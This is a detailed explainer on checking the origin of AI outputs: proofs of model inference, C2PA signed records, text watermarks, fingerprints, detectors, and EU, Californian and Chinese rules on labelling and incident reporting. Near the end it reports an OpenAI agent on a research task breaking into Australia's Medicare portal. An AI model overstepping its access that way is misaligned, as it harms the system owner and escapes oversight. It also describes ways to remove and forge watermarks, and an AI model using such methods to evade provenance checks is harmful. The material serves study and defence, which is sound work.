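| DeepProve, in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large | 16 | 526 seconds, without a graphics chip | Not given |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,000 | 14.3 hours | Not given |
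| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 24 requests of 1,024 | About 223 seconds | 2 to 3 seconds of chip time |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 16,384 | 397.5 seconds | 9.6 seconds |

The systems ran on different hardware and prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the next token, while an account number usually takes several. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but less strictly. Solberg also notes that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and that if someone cuts a reply short, the shortened version still passes. Sable covers all the generated tokens, the random choices and the rule for when to stop. However, its proofs are not zero-knowledge and would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 uses, so Solberg recommends them for open models.

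A bigger obstacle is that both systems prove a whole-number version of the model, while providers normally serve one that rounds. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies from Maverick matched the whole-number version's top choice at every position. To give customers exact proofs, a provider would have to serve the whole-number version, which can behave differently from the original. Sable's whole-number Qwen2.5 picks the same top token as the usual version only 86 percent of the time. FlashProve is also limited to 1,024 tokens, which an invoice, a supplier record and the firm's instructions could easily exceed.

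Song's FlashProve-Next is an attempt to prove what providers actually run, including rounding and hidden instructions. It checks a random sample of the calculation and allows each step a small error. If a share *s* of the work is wrong, *n* random checks all miss it with probability

(1 − *s*)ⁿ.

If half the work were wrong, ten checks would miss the errors about once in 1,000 attempts. A provider could keep generating proofs until a false one passed, so the strictest mode makes 105 checks in each of three categories.

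The drawback is that, at the default threshold, a provider could skip just under half of the work in each category and still pass. Song argues that the usual ways of saving money, such as switching to a smaller model, would invalidate far more than half. Lowering the threshold to a tenth would take 6.6 times as many checks. Even at the default threshold and in a less strict mode, one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, so this approach is not yet practical for large models.

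With a valid proof, the firm could verify which model produced the transfer order and from what text. The proof would still be valid if that text included the fraudster's account number.

### Signed model files and lists of components

A firm that runs an open model on its own servers can start by checking its downloaded files against a signed list of hashes published by the developer. A match shows that nobody has changed the weights since the developer signed them. The model may still have a dangerous flaw or a hidden behaviour that someone trained into it before the signing.

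The signature also stops matching once anyone converts the weights. Anthropic tested FlashProve on a four-bit copy of Maverick made by a third party, so a signature by Meta on the original files would not have matched it. Whoever makes such a copy has to sign the new files, and users then have to trust that person's conversion.

A list of components, often called a bill of materials, covers more of the system. It can include the model and its version, the training datasets, and the software libraries the system needs. If someone finds a flaw in one library, the firm can search its lists for affected systems. A signature on the list shows who issued it and that it is unchanged, but not that it is complete.

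A signed file or signed list doesn't show which model answered a request, because a provider can store the approved files and run others. An attestation report or a proof of the computation can show this. With Sable, anyone can recompute the commitment from an open model's weights. If the developer signed that commitment, a customer could check that the developer's weights produced the reply.

### Outputs that can be checked directly

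For some outputs, it matters much less which system made them. A computer has checked OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, so the dispute over whose ideas went into it doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

Such proofs are written in a language like Lean, in which a small program checks every step. In August 2026, a team at Anthropic had Claude agents write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. The only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. To rely on the result, a reader has to check that line and the definitions it uses, then run the checker. The proof would be just as valid if the provider had secretly used another model.

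The same approach works for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude had to fix bugs first in some cases. Such work used to take experts years. Proving the core of the seL4 operating system, for example, took 20 person-years.

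A correct proof establishes only the property that was proved. For example, a program proved not to crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size may still crash on larger ones, and it may return a wrong answer on inputs of any size.

People therefore have to judge whether the stated property is the one they need. Suppose someone asks an AI system for a program that sorts invoices by date, with a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this property. The request should also have required the output to contain every invoice exactly once.

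Experts face the same difficulty. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal had Claude translate thirty pages of new cryptographic arguments into Lean. Dalal considered the result strong evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions, but not a substitute for thorough peer review. FlashProve's slow checker, written in Lean, is proven to accept only the statements its security theorem covers, but Help Net Security reports that someone still has to read those statements by hand to confirm that they match the paper. The fast checker meant for everyday use has no such proof, although it agreed with the slow one on every test.

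The firm could ask for a proof that its payment software never sends money to an account outside the supplier file. Software with that property would have blocked the transfer in our example, whichever model prepared it.

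## How can a reader check whether content came from AI or was altered?

A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, whichever system wrote it, but no program can check a photo or a letter that way. Suppose the fraudster in the invoice case had attached a photo of a pallet of printer paper in the firm's loading bay as proof of delivery. The finance officer would want to know whether the photo came from a camera or an image generator, and whether anyone had edited it.

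An image's maker may have attached a signed record of its origin, hidden a watermark in it, or kept a fingerprint of it in a database. Otherwise, the reader has to look for signs of AI in the image itself or run software that does so.

### A signed history of one image

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft, Adobe, the BBC and others formed in 2021. The group calls such a record a Content Credential. Under its specification, *Content Credentials*, the photo of the pallet could get its record as follows.

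1. The image generator makes the picture and writes statements about it, which the standard calls assertions. They might include the name of the tool, the time, and the fact that an AI system made the picture.
2. The generator hashes the picture and adds the hash to the statements, which ties them to this picture and no other.
3. It lists the statements in a "claim", signs the claim with its secret key, and embeds everything in the image file.
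4. Someone crops the picture in an editing program that supports the standard. The program checks the existing record and writes a new one, which contains a description of the crop, a hash of the cropped picture, the old record and the result of the check. It signs the new record with its own key.
5. The officer's software checks the newest signature and the certificate behind it. It then hashes the picture and compares the result with the hash in the newest record.

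If anyone changes a pixel after the fourth step without updating the record, the hashes no longer match. But the officer can't check the older hash, because the file no longer contains the uncropped picture. According to C2PA, she has to rely on the editing program's record that the original passed its check at the time.

The history can also have gaps. If someone crops the picture in a program that ignores the standard, the program doesn't record the crop. If a program that supports the standard later opens and signs the cropped picture, C2PA treats the new signer as implicitly vouching for the crop too.

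### Who stands behind the signature

Anyone can make a pair of keys and sign a statement that a camera took a picture. The officer's software therefore checks the certificate against the C2PA trust list, which names the companies that may issue signing certificates. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, they may issue certificates only for products that C2PA has accepted into its conformance programme. Each certificate includes an assurance level, which shows how much scrutiny the product passed.

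Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) reports that companies initially only had to declare for themselves that they met the requirements, because audits were complicated and C2PA wanted to launch quickly. Older pictures may rely on certificates from an interim trust list, which C2PA froze on 1 January 2026. Pictures signed while those certificates were valid still pass, but only under the older rules, and C2PA expects checking tools to show users the difference.

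The certificate normally identifies a product, such as a camera or an image generator. The core standard leaves out the photographer's identity to protect privacy. A valid signature shows the officer which product signed the record, and that neither the record nor the picture has changed since it was signed. TV Technology's *The AI Dilemma* points out that a signature does not prove that every statement is accurate or that nothing happened before the first signature. If the fraudster had photographed a real pallet in someone else's loading bay, the picture would have passed every check.

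How far a reader can trust the statements also depends on where the product signs them. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), rates signing in a secure data centre highest. On an ordinary PC, the owner can replace any program, including the one that writes the statements. Phones are better protected because the system can confirm that nobody has modified the signing program. The study concludes that a conventional offline camera cannot give high-confidence results unless it signs the statements in secure hardware.

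### Nikon withdraws its certificates

In 2025 a firmware update let Nikon's Z6 III camera sign photos under the C2PA standard, through a service aimed mainly at media organisations and other users who need a high level of trust. Adam Horshack, a Z6 III owner, found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could combine an unsigned picture with a new one and sign the result. Nikon suspended the service on 5 September, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025).

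Horshack then got the camera to sign an exact copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane, and the signed copy passed validation. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that the suspension only stopped new users from installing certificates, so cameras that already had one could still sign images.

Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon then announced it would revoke every certificate it had issued. Horshack had argued that this was probably necessary, warning in an account published in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* that fakes signed through the flaw would otherwise continue to pass verification even after Nikon had fixed the cameras. But revocation also undermined the evidence for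 honest photos, because it can't distinguish them from fakes signed with the same certificates.

Horshack got the camera to put a genuine signature on a false record without breaking any cryptography. C2PA's FAQs, however, describe faking Content Credentials as infeasible because it would require breaking current cryptographic standards.

A signer can have an outside service sign a time-stamp showing when a record was created. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, which publishes open-source tools for the standard, a checker can then accept a signature made while the certificate was valid, even if the issuer later revoked the certificate. This keeps old photos verifiable, but it also means a fake time-stamped before the revocation could still pass.

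### Whether platforms keep the record

A signed record helps the officer only if it is still in the file. A screenshot doesn't include the record, and a messaging app or social network may remove it when re-saving the picture.

In October 2025, journalists made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it contained Content Credentials, and posted it on eight social platforms. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube showed a warning, and users had to open the video's description to see it. The warning labeled the clip "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of the platforms, sit on C2PA's steering committee.

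A platform can also read the record on upload, show a label, and then discard the record. The publication Indicator tested only the labels. In its first audit, it uploaded 516 AI-made posts to Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent.

Indicator repeated the test by May 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, each labelling 67 percent. YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved since the first audit. Some failures began with the generator, since Meta did not appear to add Content Credentials to pictures made on its own meta.ai site.

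A label is also weaker evidence than the record behind it, because the officer has to trust the platform that applied it. With the record, the officer could check the signature and read which tool made the picture.

### Counting green words

Plain text has no place to attach a signed record that would survive copying and pasting, but a watermark can survive because it is encoded in the choice of words. The best-known method comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023).

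Before the model picks each word (strictly, each token), the software uses the previous word and a secret key to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then slightly raises the scores of the green words, so the model picks them more often. The lists change with every word, so a reader sees nothing odd.

A detector with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green words. Let *T* be the number of words in the text, *g* the number of green ones, and γ the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Someone writing without the key would use about γ*T* green words by chance. The test measures how far the actual count is above that, in units of the normal random variation:

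*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)).

If half of the vocabulary is on the green list, an unmarked text of 200 words should have about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. A text with 130 green words has 30 more than expected, so *z* = 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2. Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high by chance.

Short texts are much harder to judge. If 26 of 40 words are green, the share is still 65 percent, but *z* is only 1.9, and about one unmarked text in 25 would score at least as high. Rewriting also weakens the signal. If someone replaces half of the 200 words and the new ones are green only half the time, the count falls to about 115 and *z* to 2.1. In practice both fall further, because each word's list depends on the word before it, so replacing one word also changes the list for the next.

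The calculation also assumes that each word is an independent test. If a text repeats one phrase 20 times, counting every word would count the same chance matches 20 times, so a well-designed detector counts each repeated pair of words only once.

Even a strict threshold produces some false alarms when many texts are checked. If a university treated any *z* above 4 as proof and checked 300,000 essays by people who had never used the model, it would wrongly accuse about ten writers.

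The officer can't run this test without the secret key. Anyone who has the key can deliberately write text with too many green words, so in a dispute the provider could have forged its own model's mark. A digital signature avoids both problems because checking it requires only the public key.

### SynthID's tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID, which Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, chooses each word through a small tournament among candidate words, instead of raising the scores of a fixed list of words.

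Suppose the model has written "The invoice has been" and the software draws four candidates for the next word from the model's probabilities. It gets "paid", "settled", "paid" and "processed", since a likely word can be drawn more than once. The software then uses the secret key and the preceding words to give each candidate a score of 0 or 1 for every round, as follows.

| Word | Score in round one | Score in round two |
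|---|---|---|
| Paid | 0 | 0 |
| Settled | 1 | 1 |
| Processed | 1 | 0 |

In the first round "settled" beats "paid", and "processed" beats the other "paid". In the second, "settled" beats "processed", so the model writes "settled". If the scores are equal, the software picks a winner at random. The published system used 30 rounds. Filling a tournament of that size would take more than a billion draws, so the software instead calculates how the tournament would change the probabilities.

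The detector recalculates the scores of the words in a text and averages them. Unmarked text averages about 0.5. When the tournament compares two different words, at least one has a score of 1 three times out of four, so the winners average 0.75. When both candidates are the same word, the tournament has no effect.

The green-list method lowers the probability of red-list words at each step. In SynthID's standard form, each word's probability, averaged over all possible keys, is the same as the model originally gave it, so the watermark should not make the writing worse overall.

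Google tested whether users noticed a loss of quality from watermarking, using nearly 20 million responses from its chatbot Gemini, some watermarked and some not. Thumbs-up rates for the two groups differed by about 0.01 percent and thumbs-down rates by about 0.02 percent, which could easily be chance. The trial did not measure how well the detector recognises edited text, which Dathathri and colleagues tested separately in the laboratory.

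### Text watermarks in 2026

Google already uses SynthID to watermark text. In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* announced a watermark for future Claude models to comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic hasn't published the full method, but according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations*, a secret key replaces the usual random choice when Claude has several equally natural ways to continue. This makes the method closer to SynthID than to a green list.

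OpenAI mainly watermarks images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's New AI Watermark Arrives as EU Fines for Non-Compliance Reach €15M* (2026) reports that OpenAI has not watermarked ChatGPT's text because of concerns about false positives and competition.

Few readers can check for Claude's mark themselves. Anthropic gives selected business customers a detector for their own Claude outputs and plans to widen access. Keeping the detector private makes the mark harder to attack, because an attacker with unlimited access could keep testing changes until the mark disappeared. It also means our finance officer would have to ask Anthropic, or someone it has approved, whether a letter contains the mark.

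The detector may find a watermark even if a supplier's clerk wrote the letter and used Claude only to correct the spelling or translate it. Anthropic says a mark shows that Claude may have processed the text, not that Claude wrote it. The detector may also miss very short or purely factual passages, which leave little choice of words. An account number, for example, has only one correct value, so it can't carry a watermark.

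Signed records for text are less developed. C2PA's December 2025 specification added a way to embed them in plain text files. That could help if the letter arrives as a file, but not if someone copies its words into an email.

### Removing and forging watermarks

Ordinary editing can remove a watermark. In July 2026, Reuters made 40 pictures with Meta's image generator and ran them through Meta's own detection tool. The Indian Express article *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped* reports that the tool recognised all 40 originals but failed to recognise 22 of them (55 percent) after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their size. Meta said the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

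People who deliberately try to remove a watermark succeed more often. Young and colleagues cite a 2024 competition in which the winning team removed hidden image watermarks with little visible damage to the images. The team reported a removal rate of 95.7 percent. It worked on research watermarks under the competition's rules, so the result does not show how well the watermarks in today's commercial products would resist removal.

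Watermark detection results vary more for text. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which people thoroughly rewrote watermarked text. The detector then needed about 800 tokens on average to find the watermark, with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. A watermark might therefore still be detectable in a long report after rewriting, but probably not in a short letter.

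Attackers can also forge a watermark to make a person's writing look like a model's. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Nikola Jovanović and colleagues forged and removed several published text watermarks without the secret key, with an average success rate above 80 percent. They had to send the watermarked model many queries, but these cost less than 50 dollars. A firm that treats a watermark as proof of authorship could therefore blame the wrong system, and a person could disown a text by adding a forged watermark.

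### Can any watermark be permanent?

Hanlin Zhang, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues argued in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that, under two assumptions about the attacker, no watermark can be "strong", meaning impossible to remove without making the content noticeably worse.

- The attacker can judge whether a changed text is still a good answer to the original request.
- The attacker can make small random changes that often keep the quality, and a long enough series of them can lead from one good answer to nearly any other.

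Under these assumptions, an attacker can keep changing the text and reject any change that lowers the quality. After enough steps, the text is close to a random choice among all the good answers. The detector can flag only very few of these, or it would constantly flag good answers that people wrote themselves. The final text is therefore very unlikely to carry a mark the detector can find. The attacker doesn't need the secret key or access to the detector, so keeping them private does not prevent the attack.

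*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025) tested both assumptions. Every text still had traces of the original after hundreds of changes, so the changes were far from producing a random good answer. The best automatic judges of quality were right only 77 percent of the time. The attacks removed the watermark in 26 percent of cases, but in only 10 percent after people rejected the texts that had become worse.

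These experiments do not refute the theorem, which describes what would follow if its assumptions held. A better judge of quality or a more efficient series of changes would bring practice closer to the theory, and AI models have improved since the experiments. But the results show that a theorem about all watermarks is a poor guide to how hard they are to remove at a given time.

A watermark doesn't have to be permanent to be useful. Sarah Barrington, an AI researcher at Berkeley quoted by The Indian Express, says that catching even 90 percent of cases would be "a great leap from 0". That is true if the aim is to label what ordinary users post, but it is less reassuring for the finance officer, because a fraudster has a reason to evade detection.

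### Stored fingerprints

A provider can also recognise its pictures without changing them, by keeping a fingerprint of each one. Providers use a "soft" hash as the fingerprint, which stays similar if the picture changes only slightly. The hashes used for signatures would not work, because saving a picture at a slightly lower quality changes them completely.

One simple kind shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 squares and records a 1 for each square brighter than average and a 0 for the rest, giving a string of 64 digits. If the officer's photo and a stored picture differ in three of the 64 digits, they are probably versions of the same image. Two unrelated pictures would differ in about 32.

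Platforms use fingerprints to find known images of child abuse and copies of copyrighted videos. A fingerprint still works after someone removes the signed record, because software calculates it from the picture itself. But platforms can recognise only pictures whose fingerprints are already in the database, and large databases are expensive to run. Two different pictures can also have the same fingerprint, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person check any match that matters.

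An altered image can also match the original even when the change is important. If someone changes one digit of the account number in a photo of an invoice, the grid of bright and dark squares may stay the same. The officer would then find a perfect match with the genuine invoice and could pay the wrong account.

Text providers could do something similar by storing their models' outputs and searching them for passages with the same meaning as the text being checked. In 2023 Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues tested this on a database of 15 million generated texts. The method recognised 80 to 97 percent of texts that software had paraphrased and wrongly flagged 1 percent of human writing. The provider has to keep what its users generate, which raises the privacy questions covered in a later section.

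### Combining the methods

| Method | Where the evidence is | What can defeat it | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record | Attached to the file | Screenshots, re-saving, platforms that remove it; a flawed or dishonest signer | This exact file is the one the signer vouched for |
| Watermark | In the picture or the wording | Heavy cropping or rewriting; forgery | A marked system probably produced or processed some of the content |
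| Fingerprint | In the provider's database | Edits that change the fingerprint; chance matches | The picture resembles one in the database |

Because these weaknesses differ, one method can sometimes work where another fails. OpenAI uses both signed records and SynthID watermarks on its images, according to Cnews.cz's *„Podívejte se na ruce“ už nestačí, AI obrázky dostávají digitální rodný list*. If a screenshot removes the record, the watermark may survive. OpenAI's checking tool can then confirm that a picture came from its products, but not that the picture is accurate, unedited or shown in the right context.

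Young and colleagues considered a provider that uses all three methods in a secure data centre and links them through its databases. They listed 60 combinations of results that a checking tool might get, given the known attacks and errors. Only 20, each relying on one of two routes, gave high confidence that the picture was the one the provider had signed and that its record was unchanged.

- The signed record is in the file, its signature is valid, and its hash matches the picture.
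- The record is missing, but a watermark leads to a stored copy of it, and the hash in that copy matches the picture.

Both routes end by checking an exact hash. In the second route, the watermark serves only to find the record. If the hash in that record does not match the picture, someone has changed the picture or copied the watermark from another one. A fingerprint could help an investigator tell which, but it never gave high confidence by itself.

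The figure of 20 out of 60 refers to types of result, so it does not mean that a third of the images online can be verified. Young and colleagues expect checks on most files to give no usable result until more products adopt the C2PA standard.

They also describe how accurate evidence can mislead. Suppose a warehouse worker photographs the empty loading bay to show that the paper never arrived. Someone who wants to discredit the photo uses an AI tool to erase a small mark on the floor, and the tool correctly records that AI edited the picture. A website that reads only the watermark might label the photo "AI-generated or modified", and viewers would dismiss it. A site that displayed the full record could show viewers the original and the part that changed, so they could judge the edit.

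For this reason, Young and colleagues recommend showing the public only high-confidence results and keeping the weaker ones for investigators. But the public would then get no answer about most pictures, including many for which an expert would have some useful evidence.

### When there is no mark

If the officer finds no signed record, watermark or fingerprint, the photo of the pallet may have come from an ordinary camera or from a generator that didn't mark it. A platform or the fraudster may also have removed the record. When asked whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, C2PA answers "Maybe" and warns against assuming anything from their absence alone. The officer could learn more by asking the warehouse whether any paper had arrived.

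As marked pictures become more common, people may grow more suspicious of unmarked ones. That could hurt people who have older cameras or who leave out a record for their own safety. A later section discusses this problem.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest to cover. Both text watermarks described above come from the software that picks each word, not from the model's weights. A provider controls that software on its own servers, but someone who runs the model on their own computer can use software that adds no watermark. They can also skip the step that writes a signed record for an image. The developer has no copy of what the user generates, so it can't store fingerprints either.

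Developers can try to train a watermark into a model's weights. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2024), Chenchen Gu and colleagues taught models to produce watermarked text without special software. But further training on ordinary text removed this ability, and anyone with the weights can do that training.

### Detectors that guess

The remaining option is software that looks for signs of AI in the content itself. Text detectors often measure how predictable the words are, since language models tend to produce likely ones. Image detectors learn to recognise patterns that generators leave behind. Both kinds need no help from whoever made the content, and they also work on content from open-weight models. But their result is a guess based on resemblance, and they cannot trace the content to a key or a stored copy.

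Detectors of AI-generated content can be accurate under good conditions. Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's own image and video detectors are right about 95 percent of the time when the generator is known and nobody has tried to fool them. Young and colleagues also cite research in which off-the-shelf image detectors had a precision below 70 percent on difficult tests, so more than three in ten of the pictures flagged as AI-generated were real. In other tests, deliberate attacks reduced the share of deepfakes some detectors caught to below 30 percent.

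Even with a detector that is 95 percent accurate, many flagged photos can be real if fakes are uncommon. Suppose a firm checks 1,000 photos from its suppliers, of which 100 are fake, with a detector that catches 95 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of real photos. The detector will flag 95 fakes and 45 real photos, so if the firm accuses the supplier of each flagged photo, about a third of its accusations will be wrong.

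People trust better detectors more, so the remaining errors can do more damage. Young and colleagues worry most about fakes that a highly trusted detector passes as real. In one of their experiments, training a detector on examples of attacks cut an attack's success rate from 41 to 2 percent, but new attacks and new generators require new training.

Text detectors have been less accurate for people writing in English as a second language. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam before ChatGPT existed. On average the detectors labelled 61 percent of the essays as AI-generated, apparently because people with a smaller vocabulary choose more predictable words. Detectors can also miss AI text that has been paraphrased. In Krishna and colleagues' experiments, paraphrasing reduced the detection rate of one detector,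 DetectGPT, from 70 percent to under 5 percent. Newer detectors may do better, but a supplier who writes plain English as a second language would still have reason to object if the firm relied on one.

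## What do laws require AI companies and users to record and disclose?

The EU, California and China now require many image generators to mark their pictures. If every generator did this, the finance officer would have less need to rely on a detector's uncertain result. Some laws also require companies to keep logs and report serious incidents, and a court can count missing records against the company that should have kept them.

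The EU's AI Act divides most of its duties between providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, which use the systems in their work. In the invoice example, the firm is a deployer, and the company that sold it the payment agent is the provider.

### Labels and hidden marks

Under Article 50 of the AI Act, providers must mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a way that software can detect. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes and AI-written text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

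These duties began on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The code is voluntary and adds no duties, but it gives companies that sign it a recognised way to show they comply. It calls for marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible", and offers an optional icon for visible labels.

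California's AI Transparency Act also began to apply on 2 August, and the state amended it on 30 September. The earlier version covered only systems with more than a million monthly users and required providers to offer users a visible label (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). The amending law, SB 1000, removed both provisions. Its text, published by CalMatters (2026), applies to almost any generative AI system that the public can use in California. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and offer a free tool for reading it.

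China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory national standard. The measures require both visible and hidden labels, and they require online platforms to do some of the checking.

| Rules | What people must be able to see | What providers must hide in the content | How others can detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | A label on deepfakes and on some published text | A machine-readable mark in audio, images, video and text | Software must be able to detect the mark |
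| California, as amended | No label from the AI provider | The provider, the system and its version, the time, an ID, and whether the system created or altered the content; text is exempt | A free tool from the provider or a third party |
| China | A label on text, audio, images and video that could mislead the public | File data that identifies the content as AI-generated and names the provider | Platforms must check the file data and label what they find |

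If the fraudster generates the photo of the pallet, they will ignore a duty to add a visible label. The hidden mark is more useful because the provider adds it whatever the user wants. China's rules let a user ask for content without the visible label, but the provider must first make the user responsible for labelling it, and must keep a record of who received it for at least six months. An investigator might use that record to find the fraudster through the provider.

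California's law does not require any mark in AI-generated text, such as a fake letter, but the EU's law does, which is why Anthropic announced a watermark for Claude's writing.

Platforms can still remove a mark after the provider has added it. Article 50 puts duties on providers and deployers, but not on the platforms that carry their content. California's AB 2713, as reproduced by GovBuddy, does cover large platforms. From 1 January 2027, they may not "knowingly strip" data about a file's origin if they can technically avoid it. They must also tell users whether such data is attached to the content or associated with it, according to CalMatters. Platforms could dispute whether they acted "knowingly", but a platform that journalists have already caught removing the data would find it hard to claim it didn't know.

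Starting in January 2027, California will also bar businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue from passing off a customer-service chatbot as human, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026). If a customer asks for a person, the business must make a good-faith effort to connect them to one within 15 minutes.

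A company that operates in several places has to satisfy all of these rules. The experts who led the EU code's work on marking said the code's rules were aligned with California's, in a statement quoted in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*. But Otsuka and colleagues warn that an agent that complies with Article 50 may still violate China's labelling rules.

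### Who has to keep logs

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include many systems that sort job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and AI safety components in certain products. Paying supplier invoices isn't listed as a high-risk use, so the firm in our example probably has no duty under the Act to log what its agent does. Bookkeeping law usually requires the firm to keep the invoice and the payment record, but these documents don't show where the agent got the account number.

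For high-risk systems, three articles divide up the work.

- Article 12 requires the system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs that are under its control.
- Article 26 requires the deployer to keep the logs that are under the deployer's control.

Providers and deployers must keep their logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. A bank can keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to inform individuals when the system helps make decisions about them and to assign competent people to oversee it.

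Article 26 covers only logs "under their control," so an employer that rents a hiring system over the internet may have no logs it must keep if they are all on the provider's servers. The employer would have to secure access to them in its contract.

Article 12 is also vague about what the log should contain. It requires logs to record events that help people identify risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor its operation (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). It sets a specific minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act has no comparable list for a hiring system.

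Article 12 also doesn't require tamper-evident logs, and it doesn't mention hashes, signatures or any other protection against later changes. The software vendor TensorTrail nevertheless presents "immutable audit traces", hash chains and Merkle roots as its answer to the article in *EU AI Act Article 12*. Such features would make a log far better evidence, but a log that an administrator could edit might also satisfy the article's wording. A regulator could still object to a badly protected log on other grounds, such as the Act's general cybersecurity requirements.

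None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for systems embedded in regulated products.

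The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the lateness of both the technical standards that would show companies how to comply and the national bodies meant to supervise them. The delay also gives the people writing the standards time to decide how a log should be protected.

### Who must be told about an incident

The EU and California both set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. California's deadlines come from SB 53, a 2025 law. It requires some developers of advanced models to report critical safety incidents, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

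| Rule | Who reports | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Provider | The national market surveillance authority | Within 15 days of learning of the incident; 10 days for a death; two days for a widespread violation or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU, high-risk systems | Deployer | The provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately |
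| EU, the most capable general-purpose models | Provider | The European Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay |
| California, SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| California, SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | Developer of a frontier model | A suitable authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |

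In the Australian case, OpenAI had documented its agent's break-in at the Medicare portal by 12 August 2026 but did not email Services Australia until 10 September. If a 15-day deadline had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it sent the email.

But a 15-day deadline would not have shortened the eight weeks between the break-in and 12 August, because the time limits start when the company learns of an incident. A company that reviews its logs late therefore gets a later deadline, and so benefits from poor monitoring unless a regulator can show that it should have noticed sooner.

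The incident also probably fell outside both sets of rules. Most of SB 53's categories of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, and nobody has reported any of these in the Medicare case. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The EU's deadlines for high-risk systems would not have applied to a break-in at an Australian agency by an agent on a research task. Those deadlines will have little practical effect before December 2027 anyway, because the amending regulation also postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk.

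Even a timely report might not have reached the victim. Under both sets of rules, the developer must report to a government office in the EU or California but does not have to contact the organisation whose computers its agent entered. Data protection laws often require organisations to report breaches of personal data, within 72 hours under the GDPR, but Services Australia could not have reported a breach it had not noticed. Requiring developers to notify the owner of the affected system would address this more directly than shortening the deadline.

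### When missing records count against a company

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives companies a stronger reason to keep records. It makes manufacturers liable for damage their defective products cause, even without negligence, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market after that date.

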